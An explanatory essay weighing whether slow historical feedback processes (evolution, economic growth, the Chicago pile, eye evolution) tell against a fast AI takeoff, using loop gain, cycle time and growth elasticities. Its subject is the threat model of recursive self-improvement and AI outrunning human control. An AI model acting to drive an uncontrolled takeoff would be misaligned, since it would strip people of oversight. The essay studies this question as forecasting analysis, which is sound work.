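# Gradual feedback processes in history as evidence about fast AI takeoff

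## The argument from gradual feedback processes

In a feedback process, the results of each round help drive the next. Biological evolution, economic growth, the accumulation of human culture and the use of tools to make other tools are all feedback processes to some degree, and all took decades, millennia or longer to produce their largest changes. Since the 1960s, some researchers have expected artificial intelligence to develop faster. They argue that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each generation of systems would help build a better one, and the whole sequence might take only months. Sceptics reply that feedback processes are common in history and hardly any have led to runaway change.

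*Value Explosions Are Rare*, by the economist Robin Hanson, gives the most general form of the sceptical argument. Hanson argues that returns usually diminish, so that each further gain in one good thing adds less to other good things. Sometimes a gain does make the next one easier, but such cases are uncommon and almost always hold only within a limited range. For example, a company may hope that one more product feature will attract customers, whose money will pay for another feature, and so on to vast profits. Hanson advises anyone asked to fund the start of such a chain to demand "concrete indicators" that this case is an exception. Applied to AI, the argument is that AI can help to improve AI, but this alone does not show that the loop will be one of the rare ones that run fast and far. The burden of proof is on those who expect it to be.

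Hanson allowed two exceptions. The first is chain reactions that destroy value, which are much more common than those that create it. For example, one broken part can crash a car, and a fire in one corner can burn down a house. The second is the world as a whole, where improving all the little things has, on average, made further improvement easier. He called this effect remarkably robust for humans and wished for a better model of it. This second exception is awkward for the sceptics because the growth of the world economy is also one of their main examples.

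### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea under dispute goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965), by the mathematician Irving John Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge kept this proviso when he quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but Yudkowsky left it out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

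Good's reasoning supports little beyond the existence of a loop. In the passage, he gives no figure for how much better each successor would be or how long it would take to build. If each machine improved on the last by a smaller margin, his premises would still hold, but there would never be an explosion. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his reasoning about the loop does not depend on the date.

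Later writers separated the mechanism in Good's idea from its speed. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days to months. Recursive self-improvement can happen without a fast takeoff, and the philosopher Toby Ord considers it entirely possible that it will bring important growth in capabilities that falls short of explosive progress. Partial versions of recursive self-improvement already exist. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) described laboratories as close to automating their research cycle, with humans still involved. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that developers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, use AI to write more than 80 percent of their code but have to check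 it line by line.

Sceptics often argue against a narrower scenario, which Hanson calls a local explosion. In his description, quoted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016), a single AI system and a small supporting team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find one big innovation in software architecture and use it to pull ahead of everyone else. Progress in this scenario is both fast and concentrated in one project. The historical cases are mostly evidence about speed, and fast progress doesn't require concentration, since many companies could in principle speed up together.

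### Cascades, cycles, insights and recursion

People use the word "feedback" for several different mechanisms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has argued with Hanson about this question since the 1990s, distinguished four of them in two blog posts from November 2008, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* and *Recursion, Magic*.

In a cascade, each development makes new and different ones possible. Farming tied people to one place and made trade repeatable; repeated trade led to records of debt, which led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which allowed some people to spend their whole lives on one subject. Yudkowsky pointed out that a cascade can look like a sudden break in the historical record even when the pressure behind it stays constant, and he compared the human line's departure from the other apes to falling up a flight of stairs.

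A cycle is a repeated process whose output becomes its own next input. Yudkowsky's example is a worker who turns a potato and an hour of labour into a potato clock, sells the clock for two potatoes and starts again. Because each round works the same way, an economist can measure it. Whether a cycle fades or grows depends on its loop gain, the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement causes in the next round.

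An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve. Newton's calculus is the standard example. A child who learns how to add gains a smaller insight, since she no longer needs to memorize each sum. Yudkowsky contrasts this with imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, and later to add six to odd numbers, but never evolve general addition because the special cases cover nearly everything they meet. Insights can lead to other insights, but they do not cycle, since nobody can repeat Newton's step to get a calculus twice as powerful.

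Recursion means that a process improves its own ability to produce further results. Yudkowsky illustrated it with household savings in a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. A salary adds the same amount every year, so savings grow in a straight line. Buying a single bond adds some interest, but recursion requires earnings that keep increasing the ability to earn. An optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster machine code, comes close to recursion because it can process its own source code and become faster. But it still makes the same kinds of improvement, so its ability to improve itself hardly changes.

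People disagree about what belongs in this last category. A reader of *Recursion, Magic* asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive, when so many innovations have widened the range of things that people can deliberately improve. Ten years earlier, Hanson (1998) had made a similar argument in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, an internet forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. He wrote that cultures change themselves by choosing what adults teach the young, and so are as "self-enhancing" as anyone could ask. If he is right, human history is full of recursive processes, and their slow pace is direct evidence about AI. The evidence is much weaker if, as Yudkowsky argues, that history consists mostly of cascades and cycles run by a brain that stayed roughly the same.

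### Jumps, fast growth and large effects

In the same 1998 exchange, Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. The confusion is partly due to the word "explosion", which can mean a jump in a single step, fast continuous growth or a large total effect.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a technological discontinuity, or jump, as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would suggest. AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate. Ratings of chess programs, for example, jumped in 2007 by a little over five years' worth of progress. The definition excludes the moment when a measure first rises from zero, because otherwise the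 first scooter of any brand would count as an infinitely large discontinuity. Applying the definition also requires judgement about how to extend the old trend.

Growth can be extremely fast without any jump in this sense. In the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes. It grew by a factor of about 16,000, yet each minute continued the trend of the minute before. AI Impacts accepts that an intelligence explosion would likewise not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, although people living through it might not notice the difference.

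An effect can become large without a jump or fast growth. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) considered a six-year-old's standard of intelligence, which is how much someone knows and can do. By that standard, he judged that people had become vastly more intelligent over the past hundred thousand years.

This matters for the sceptical argument because a fast takeoff requires fast growth but not jumps. Hanson found sharp changes in historical growth rates but not in levels; he remarked that the number of Cro-Magnons did not rise a hundredfold in a few years. An abstract on his page *The Economics of Science Fiction*, also from September 1998, suggests that the world economy, then doubling every 15 years, might within about fifty years move to a growth mode with a doubling time of between one month and four years. At the fast end of that range, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold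 in a year without a jump. Hanson nevertheless rejected the prospect of "AI gods in a few weeks". A historical process without jumps is therefore weak evidence against a fast takeoff unless we know how long each round of the feedback loop took, and why.

The philosopher David Thorstad uses "discontinuity" more loosely. *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, here the general intelligence of artificial agents; a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate; and a claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Fast continuous growth could cause such a discontinuity and still score zero on AI Impacts' scale.

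### Versions of the argument since 1996

Hanson was making the argument on the Extropians list before he debated Yudkowsky there. In *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, he wrote that tightly integrated groups had already tried to augment themselves, "with poor success", and that progress came from many little improvements across the whole economy. In 1998 Yudkowsky proposed a "seed AI", a program able to rewrite its own code. He postulated a point beyond which every gain in intelligence would make the code more efficient, and that efficiency would yield an equal or larger gain in intelligence. Hanson asked where such conclusions came from, if not from analogy with other cases of growing intelligence, and he drew three lessons from the human case. First, smarter creatures are better at carrying out any given improvement, but they try the easy, large improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder.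 Second, growth is social, because the whole world economy improves together and no single creature improves itself. Third, easy, large improvements are very rare, so growth comes mainly from accumulating small ones. His "big question" was why an isolated seed AI should find a very long stream of easy big wins when nothing comparable had done so.

Some of these lessons are stronger than others. People pick the easiest gains first, and the same should hold for any sensible improver; Hanson returned to this point later that month as the force working against acceleration. The lesson that growth is social describes how humans have to work, since no one person can know or use more than a small part of what an economy knows. It is unclear how this would apply to thousands of copies of one program. The rarity of big wins is a generalization from history, and Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to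 superhuman*, disputed it the same day, reading the history of AI as a few breakthroughs amid many failures. Hanson replied, persuasively, that if half a dozen insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at programming AI as the experts.

Making a forecast from these lessons requires a set of comparable cases, which forecasters call a reference class. In a message of 17 September 1998, Hanson listed candidates and asked Yudkowsky which he would accept. They included the evolution of the biosphere, world economic growth, human and animal learning, the growth of cities, the domestication of animals, scientific progress and advances in computer hardware.

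Bryan Caplan, another economist, made the point more bluntly in *My Superintelligence Skepticism* (2013). He wrote that self-reinforcing processes in the real world "eventually asymptote", meaning that they approach a ceiling in ever smaller steps. He added that adults with high IQs do not grow smarter over time, even when they devote their lives to studying intelligence. Readers of the post on Econlib (2013) objected at once. One of them, jsalvatier, replied that people have no powerful way to modify their own brains, whereas a machine with access to its source code does, and that a process which must stop eventually need not stop at a level Caplan would find reasonable. The second objection is a real problem for Caplan's argument, because a curve that levels off can still climb quickly and its ceiling can be far above the human level.

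The same gap affects a later essay by Newman, a software engineer, written when GPT-4 was a current model. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives three examples of feedback loops that did not lead to runaway improvement. Teachers learn from other teachers, but teaching has not become dramatically better as a result. Engineers design chips with software that runs better on better chips, yet chip progress has stayed within bounds. Evolution acts on mutation rates and mate selection, which affect how evolution itself works, but this has not produced a "biological singularity". Newman also describes an imaginary company that spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3 percent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than sixteen years to recover the cost of the research, and the savings cannot fund an accelerating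 series of further improvements.

The widget company example is the most useful part of the essay because it gives a reason for the slowness, namely that each round returns less than it cost. The essay's broadest claim, that no recursive process in the Earth's history has spiralled completely out of control, is weaker evidence than it sounds. Newman's own example of a limit is an invasive species that spreads rapidly and stops only when it has covered all the available territory. Newman concedes that AI could be the first process to break the pattern.

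AI Impacts makes the same observation in terms of base rates, arguing that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate events. It treats the matter as open and says it would change its view given either a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop or a quantitative model, built on the present relationships between the variables, that yields very fast growth. More recently, Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* looks at the AI industry rather than history. Lambert argues that a true runaway needs a closed loop, gains that grow from one model to the next, and no loss of efficiency along the way. He expects friction to break all of these conditions and progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

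### The premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many processes in nature and history have fed on their own results.
2. Nearly all of them unfolded slowly, or sped up for a while and then levelled off.
3. They did so because of general features of improvement: the easy gains go first, most gains are small, and sooner or later a bottleneck takes over, that is, an input which the loop does not itself increase and which limits the speed of the whole.
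4. AI systems that improve AI belong to the same reference class and face the same obstacles.
5. Nobody has produced evidence strong enough to mark AI out as an exception.

The conclusion is that AI improving AI will probably be gradual too, and that a fast takeoff is unlikely.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Without it, the argument is just a list of slow cases, which is misleading if each case was slow for a reason that is absent from AI research. Yudkowsky denied premise 4 in 1998, arguing that nature contains no self-enhancing intelligences. Premise 5 describes the evidence at a given date, so it can stop being true as the evidence changes. The historical cases do not all test the same premises.

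| Cases | Premises | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The evolution of the eye | 1 and 3 | Did a better eye speed up the next improvement, or did selection do all the work from outside? |
| Other evolutionary loops | 1 and 2 | How fast can a loop run when every round takes a generation? |
| Human brains and culture | 2 and 3 | Do Hanson's three lessons hold for the closest known relative of intelligence improving itself? |
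| Farming, industry and economic growth | 2 | Have growth rates themselves risen sharply, against the picture of a uniformly gradual past? |
| Tools that make tools | 3 and 4 | How much of a tool's benefit flows back into toolmaking, and what must people still supply? |
| AI research | 4 and 5 | Do the historical obstacles exist here, and how strong is the loop? |

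## When a feedback loop dies out, grows steadily or explodes

The speed of a feedback loop depends mainly on its loop gain, k, which is how much further improvement each improvement causes, and its cycle time, which is how long one trip round the loop takes. A low gain or a long cycle time can make a historical process slow, and the two have different implications for AI.

### Adding up the rounds

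Suppose that someone makes a first improvement of size g. The next round adds kg, the round after that adds k²g, and so on. If k is below one, the additions shrink and the total settles at

g / (1 − k)

A gain of 0.5 eventually doubles the first improvement, a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and a gain of 0.99 by a hundred. A loop with a gain below one can amplify an improvement a great deal, but then it stops until something outside the loop supplies another. At a gain of exactly one, every round adds the same amount, so the total rises in a straight line without limit. Above one, each round adds more than the last. After a hundred rounds, the total is about 138,000 times the first improvement at a gain of 1.1, but only about ten times at 0.9.

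The formula treats k as constant, which it rarely is. The gain of an optimizing compiler, for example, drops to about zero after one round.

The widget company from *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* shows how to work out k for a real process. Its $5 million of research saves $300,000 a year. The company can reinvest only what it saves, so the gain depends on how long the savings last. If the new process is obsolete after ten years, it saves $3 million in total, and k is 0.6. By the formula, the first $5 million then leads to $12.5 million of research in total, and the loop dies out.

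Even if the savings lasted forever and every dollar of later research worked as well as the first, the savings would grow by about 6 percent a year, doubling roughly every twelve years, and would not explode. In practice, later research would also return less. A second improvement of 3 percent applies to a bill of $9.7 million instead of $10 million, so it saves only $291,000, and the company can never save more than the bill itself unless lower prices bring in more customers. Newman's loop is slow both because its gain is low and because the money comes back over many years.

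### The Chicago pile

Physicists have measured both quantities precisely for nuclear chain reactions. In autumn 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite bricks in a squash court at the University of Chicago, with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide in alternate layers. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and k is the average number of these that split another atom. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so k rose with every layer. During construction, strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept k safely below one.

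A few uranium atoms always split spontaneously, and their neutrons corresponded to g. While k was below one, the neutron intensity settled at a level that rose steeply as k approached one. The team measured the intensity by leaving a piece of indium foil near the centre every night. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports that the foil registered 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54. After correcting for the part of the increase that was due to size alone, Fermi could extend the curve and predict that k would reach one at about layer 56.

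The team finished layer 57 and ran the final test on 2 December. According to *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, they spent the morning pulling the last cadmium rod out in steps. Each time, the pen on the chart recorder rose and then levelled off, as Fermi said it would. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said, "This is going to do it." This time the pen kept climbing. Argonne National Laboratory recounts that a man named Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope of an emergency rod.

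With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, so a thousand neutrons in one round led to 1,000.6 in the next. Yudkowsky compared this with a k of 0.9994, which is lower by little more than a tenth of a percent. By the formula, a k of 0.9994 multiplies the stray neutrons by at most about 1,700, while a k of 1.0006 sets no limit. Anyone who had extrapolated from the first fifty layers without knowing about k would not have predicted the change.

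Accounts differ on how fast the intensity grew and for how long. The popular account is that it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Fermi wrote that it doubled about every minute with the cadmium out, although he also gave a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) puts the critical run at only 4.5 minutes. The 16,000-fold rise implied by the popular account is therefore uncertain, but all the accounts agree that a doubling took a minute or two.

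The growth could also be much slower. Fermi found that with one control rod only a centimetre past the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. Anyone watching for ten minutes would have seen a rise of 3 or 4 percent, even though the reaction was already self-sustaining.

### The same gain with a shorter cycle

A doubling time of minutes is surprisingly long, because most neutrons leave the splitting atom at once, slow down and meet another nucleus in about a thousandth of a second. That figure comes from Craig (2006), *Criticality and time constants*, and applies to a reactor with a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons. The reaction in the pile grew slowly because a small minority of neutrons are delayed, appearing only when fragments of the split atom decay.

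*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, describes a 1942 experiment that measured delayed neutrons. The physicists Snell, Nedzel and Ibser placed 106 pounds of uranium oxide near a cyclotron, bombarded it with neutrons, switched the machine off and counted the neutrons that still emerged. After a strong bombardment, they could detect these for about thirteen minutes. About 1 percent of all the neutrons came at least a hundredth of a second late, and about 0.07 percent came as much as a minute late.

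Later measurements put the delayed share for fresh uranium fuel at about 0.7 percent. The average delay is about 12.5 seconds, according to *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary*. The average cycle time is then

0.993 × 0.001 s + 0.007 × 12.5 s ≈ 0.09 s

which is about ninety times the cycle time of the fast neutrons alone. When k is only slightly above one, the doubling time is roughly 0.69 times the cycle time divided by (k − 1). With k at 1.0006, this gives about 100 seconds, between Fermi's one minute and the popular two. Without the delayed neutrons, at exactly the same k, it gives about 1.2 seconds. Fourteen doublings would have taken 16 seconds instead of 28 minutes. Within a minute the intensity would have risen about four quadrillion-fold, if nothing had stopped it.

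Cycle time therefore matters as much as gain. The delayed neutrons also show how a slow loop can become a fast one. At a k of 1.0006, the fast neutrons alone had a gain of only about 0.994, so the reaction could not sustain itself without the delayed ones. Once k exceeds about 1.007, the fast neutrons sustain the reaction by themselves, and the delay no longer limits how quickly it grows. An International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) training text gives the example of a reactor with a k of 1.012, no delayed neutrons and a shorter cycle than the Chicago pile's. Its power would rise more than sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and almost 500 million-fold in a tenth of a second.

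### When improvement changes the rate of improvement

In the pile, k was the same whether there were a thousand neutrons or a trillion. In a recursive process, the growth rate itself can change. Economists describe this with the equation

dA/dt = c × Aᵉ

A is the level of a technology or capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and c sets the initial speed. The exponent e is an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of improvement when A rises by 1 percent. The values below assume a starting level of 1 and an initial growth rate of 10 percent a year.

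| Elasticity e | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 19 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.80 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 6.69 | 7.39 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 400 | no finite value |

When e is below one, the growth rate falls from 10 percent a year at the start to about 5 percent in year 19. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this "fizzling out", although the level never stops rising. When e is exactly one, growth stays at 10 percent a year and the curve is exponential. When e is above one, the growth rate rises, reaching 200 percent a year by year 19. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration if it happens without any increase in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. The three paths are hard to tell apart in year 5.

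A process keeps itself going if k is above one, and speeds up if e is above one. The Chicago pile had a k above one, but its e was exactly one because the number of neutrons grew in proportion to the number already there.

Most loops have several steps, and a loop's strength is the product of its steps' elasticities. For example, suppose that 1 percent more efficient algorithms make AI systems 0.8 percent more capable, and that 1 percent more capable systems speed up algorithmic research by 0.5 percent. The strength of the loop is then 0.4. If either elasticity drops to nearly zero, so does the strength of the loop, even if the other step is strong. When several loops run side by side, their strengths add up.

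A common model of research, published by the economist Charles Jones in 1995, shows how closing a loop can change e. In this model the rate of improvement is proportional to

Lᵅ × A¹⁻ᵇ

where L is the number of researchers. The exponent a is usually below one because researchers duplicate each other's work, and b measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, e is 1 − b, which is below one whenever ideas get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains what changes if AI systems do the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises along with A, and e becomes 1 + a − b. If a is 0.7 and b is 0.5, for instance, e rises from 0.5 to 1.2, although ideas are just as hard to find as before. A field that slowed down under human researchers could thus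 speed up under AI researchers. Whether it would depends on the actual elasticities, and for AI in 2026 Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is below the threshold but rising.

The value of e also depends on the scale used to measure A. In Ord's example, chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. People who describe a historical process as gradual therefore need to specify the scale they are using.

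### Why a vertical asymptote needs shorter and shorter cycles

In the last row of the table, A exceeds every finite level before year 20. Its curve has a vertical asymptote, also known as a singularity. Ord shows that a real feedback loop can't follow such a curve unless its cycle time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

The equation describes improvements that feed back continuously and without delay. A real loop runs in steps, since someone has to design, build and test each new system before it can contribute to the next. If each step takes at least a month, at most 240 steps fit into twenty years. Each step adds a finite amount, so however quickly the additions grow, the total is finite.

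Ord proves that a feedback loop can reach an asymptote only if its cycle times add up to a finite total and its gains add up to infinity. He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Suppose that AIs doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period.

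A feedback loop can reach an asymptote, where growth becomes infinite in a finite time, only if its cycle time shrinks fast enough to fit infinitely many rounds into that time. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the cycle time shrinks towards zero, but only about 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years. The number of rounds stays finite over any finite period, so no finite gain per round can produce an asymptote. If the cycle time shrinks fast enough, even tiny and diminishing gains produce one, provided that they add up without limit.

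This result rules out infinite growth for nearly all real loops, but growth can still be very fast. For example, if a loop starts at 2 and each round takes exactly one year and adds the square of the current level, the level rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, and after five years it has grown more than a trillion-fold. Ord warns against reading his result as reassurance, noting that even a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year.

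Long cycles are still a serious obstacle to a fast takeoff. If each round takes months, a takeoff within days to months leaves time for only a few rounds, and each would have to bring an enormous gain. Ord thinks cycle times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. In AI research, a loop can take decades for a new way of printing circuits on chips, months for better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), and seconds for changes to a scaffold (the software that surrounds a model). He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same. They would then resemble the fast neutrons in the Chicago pile, which could not sustain the reaction alone. If he is wrong and the fast loops have a gain above one, the slow ones would no longer hold back AI research.

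Ord finds it plausible that growth speeds up while AI systems take over the work and shorten the cycle, then settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off. Observers could not safely predict this course from early data. If monthly growth rates rose from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and kept rising at that pace forever, the curve would not reach infinity in a finite time, even though the early figures suggest that it would.

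### Four reasons why a recursive process may look gradual

When the **gain is below one**, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress depends on a steady supply of improvements from outside. You can recognize such a process by cutting off the supply and seeing whether progress stops. The process is evidence about AI only if the cause of its low gain also applies to AI research. Small differences in gain matter a great deal when the gain is close to one, as the last few layers of the Chicago pile showed.

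A loop that improves by 1 percent per round needs about seventy rounds to double. With twenty-year rounds, this takes 1,400 years, but with one-day rounds it takes ten weeks. A loop with long rounds looks gradual by the calendar even though it may be growing quickly per round, so its slowness would not carry over to a loop with shorter rounds.

A loop may have a high gain until it hits a bottleneck, which means it runs short of something that it does not produce itself. Newman estimates that if AI systems did half of the tasks in AI research, the effect would be like doubling the number of researchers, and if they did 90 percent, it would be like having ten times as many. Even if the machines were infinitely fast, the remaining tenth would still take people as long as before. Cunningham and colleagues name computing power for experiments and high-quality data as other possible bottlenecks.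 Such a loop speeds up when someone supplies more of the scarce input or finds a substitute for it.

**An early ceiling.** Growth may be fast at first and then stop because little room for improvement remains. Ord lists possible ceilings for AI, including the physical limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks, a lack of training data and the limits of intelligence. People can also impose a ceiling from outside, as they did with the Chicago pile, whose reaction could have kept growing. On 2 December 1942, it stopped at about half a watt because its automatic safety rods fell in while k was still above one. Ten days later the team ran it at 200 watts and, Smyth records, went no higher because of the danger of radiation to people in and around the building.

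## The evolution of the eye

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin admitted that it was hard to imagine how natural selection could form a complex eye. He argued that it could if animals inherited slight variations in their eyes and if a series of intermediate eyes, each useful to its owner, linked the simplest eye to the most complex. Oakley and Pankey (2008), in *Opening the “Black Box”*, explain that Darwin could not examine the extinct ancestors, so he pointed to living animals, whose eyes range from very simple to very complex. Biologists have since reconstructed much of the sequence and estimated how long it could have taken.

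The eye improved in many small steps, each building on the last. This was a slow feedback process only if a better eye made the next improvement come sooner.

### From light-sensitive cells to a lens

An animal can use light without forming an image. The simplest light-sensitive cells only register how bright the surroundings are. This is enough for an animal to set its body clock, judge its depth in water, avoid harmful ultraviolet light or detect when it has burrowed to the surface. The biologist Dan-Eric Nilsson calculated in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour* (2009) that a cell with no special structures could register brightness even by moonlight.

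Dark pigment on one side of a light-sensitive cell blocks the light from that side, so the cell's response depends on direction. Animals already had such pigments, which protect cells from light damage, and the first shading may have been a by-product. An animal with a single shaded cell can move its body to compare the brightness in different directions, then swim towards or away from the light. *Neuronal connectome of a sensory-motor circuit for visual navigation* (2014) describes a slightly more advanced "two-pixel" eye in the larvae of a marine worm. It suggests that the first images any animal saw may have been a dark field at the bottom of the ocean and a bright one at the top.

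An animal with several shaded cells facing in different directions no longer has to move to find out where light is coming from. A patch of cells that sinks into a cup has this effect, because each cell receives light from a different part of the scene. A deeper cup narrows each cell's view and sharpens the image, which lets the animal steer by rocks and other fixed objects.

A narrower view also lets in less light. A cell with a view of 25 degrees receives 1/42 as much light as one with a view of 180 degrees. Nilsson found that even daylight would be too dim for a cup eye made of ordinary cells. In the cells of real cup eyes, the membrane that holds the light-sensitive pigment is folded into a stack of layers. Each layer absorbs at most 0.1 percent of the light that reaches it. At that rate, the 1,300 or so layers in a human rod cell absorb about 73 percent of the light, but doubling that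 number would raise this only to about 93 percent. Nilsson estimated that stacking alone would allow each cell's view to narrow to about 10 degrees, which is still too coarse for chasing prey or recognizing a mate.

A smaller opening also sharpens the image, but dims it by admitting less light. The extreme case is a pinhole eye, like that of the nautilus, a shelled relative of the squid. But the nautilus may not simply have kept an early form of eye. *The genome of Nautilus pompilius illuminates eye evolution and biomineralization* reports that it has nearly all the main genes that control lens formation in other species, but that its lineage has lost one.

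A lens can produce an image that is both sharp and bright. It collects light over its whole surface and directs it onto much smaller cells. A lens one millimetre across has ten thousand times the area of a cell ten micrometres across, and Nilsson puts the largest possible gain at about a hundred million. A lens can begin as transparent cells that fill the cup and may support its shape or filter out ultraviolet light. If these cells produce more of certain proteins, they bend light more strongly, and even a slight increase improves the image. With a good lens, an animal can spot prey, predators and mates from a distance.

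*What if eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, including Nilsson, 2025) tested the last part of this sequence by evolving simulated animals that had to tell food from poison by sight. Each animal learned the task from scratch with the eye it had inherited, and its success influenced the eyes of the next generation. At first only the size of the pupil could change. The pupils shrank almost to pinholes, which made the image sharper but so dark that performance stopped improving.

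After thirty generations, the researchers also allowed a transparent element in front of the retina to change its shape and its ability to bend light. The first random shapes made vision worse. By generation 50, slightly convex shapes had evolved, and focused lenses with wide pupils followed. By generation 130, the animals could find food reliably. We can't infer from these generation counts how long the same changes took in nature, because the program used an efficient search method and altered the traits of the eye directly, without simulating the genes behind them. But the simulation supports the claim that a shortage of light makes a lens useful.

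### Nilsson and Pelger's estimate

In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994), Nilsson and Susanne Pelger calculated how many generations it would take for a flat patch to evolve into an eye with a lens. The patch had a layer of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. They worked out a series of shapes in which the patch sinks into a cup, the opening narrows and a lens forms, with every small change making the image sharper. They then divided the series into 1,829 steps, each a 1 percent change in, for example, the length, width or protein density of a part.

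These steps compound, so the total amount of change is

1.01¹⁸²⁹ ≈ 80 million

A thread one millimetre long that grew by the same factor would reach about 80 kilometres.

To turn steps into generations, Nilsson and Pelger used a standard formula from the study of breeding. The change per generation, as a fraction of a trait's average, is the product of three numbers:

- Heritability is the share of the variation between individuals that their offspring inherit. They set it at 0.5.
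- The intensity of selection measures how far the animals that become parents differ from the average. They set it at 0.01, which means that the parents are better by one hundredth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.
- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average. They set it at 0.01, so a typical individual differs from the average by about 1 percent.

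Multiplying these gives

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005

or 0.005 percent per generation. The number of generations, n, then follows from

1.00005ⁿ = 1.01¹⁸²⁹

n = 1,829 × ln 1.01 / ln 1.00005 ≈ 364,000

Each 1 percent step thus takes about 199 generations. Many small aquatic animals have roughly one generation a year, so the whole sequence would take them about 364,000 years.

The estimate is pessimistic because it assumes little variation and very weak selection. It also assumes that the changes happen one after another, although selection can act on several parts of an eye at once. The number of generations is inversely proportional to each of the three numbers, so selection ten times weaker would raise it to 3.6 million.

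Nilsson and Pelger chose the sequence of shapes themselves, checked that each change would improve the image and calculated how long the sequence would take. Popular accounts have often described this work as a computer simulation, a mistake that Gregory (2008) corrects in *The Evolution of Complex Organs*. Unlike Tiwary and colleagues' program, it had no virtual animals that mutated, competed or reproduced. Gregory also points out that real eyes did not necessarily follow this straight path. The model shows that a path of small improvements exists and that selection could follow it quickly by geological standards.

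### Objections to the estimate

Oakley and Pankey describe an important criticism that Hansen made in 2003, which is that the model treats every feature as free to change on its own. Many genes affect several parts of the body, so a mutation that improves one feature of the eye may damage another feature or a different organ. Such side effects would slow evolution, though Hansen suggested that a spare copy of the gene could avoid them, because one copy can change while the other keeps its original function.

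Selection can also get stuck on a design that no small change would improve, even when a very different one would be better. In a 2007 bachelor's thesis in physics at Indiana University, Dov Rhodes estimated the effect using a computer search method modelled on evolution. According to the abstract in pos-darwinista's *Rhodes detona a pesquisa de Nilsson e Pelger* (2013), ignoring such dead ends makes the estimated number of generations too low by a factor of at least five. An undergraduate thesis is weak evidence for the exact factor, but even a factor of five would give only about 1.8 million generations.

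The assumption of constant selection could matter more. Eldredge (2008) writes in *Casting an Eye on Complexity* that, in his experience as a palaeontologist, most species are not accumulating adaptive change most of the time. Adaptation seems to happen mainly when new species form, often after a wave of extinctions. If selection favoured sharper vision in only one generation out of a hundred, the sequence would take 36 million generations. This would still fit into the history of animal life, but the eye would not improve during most of that time.

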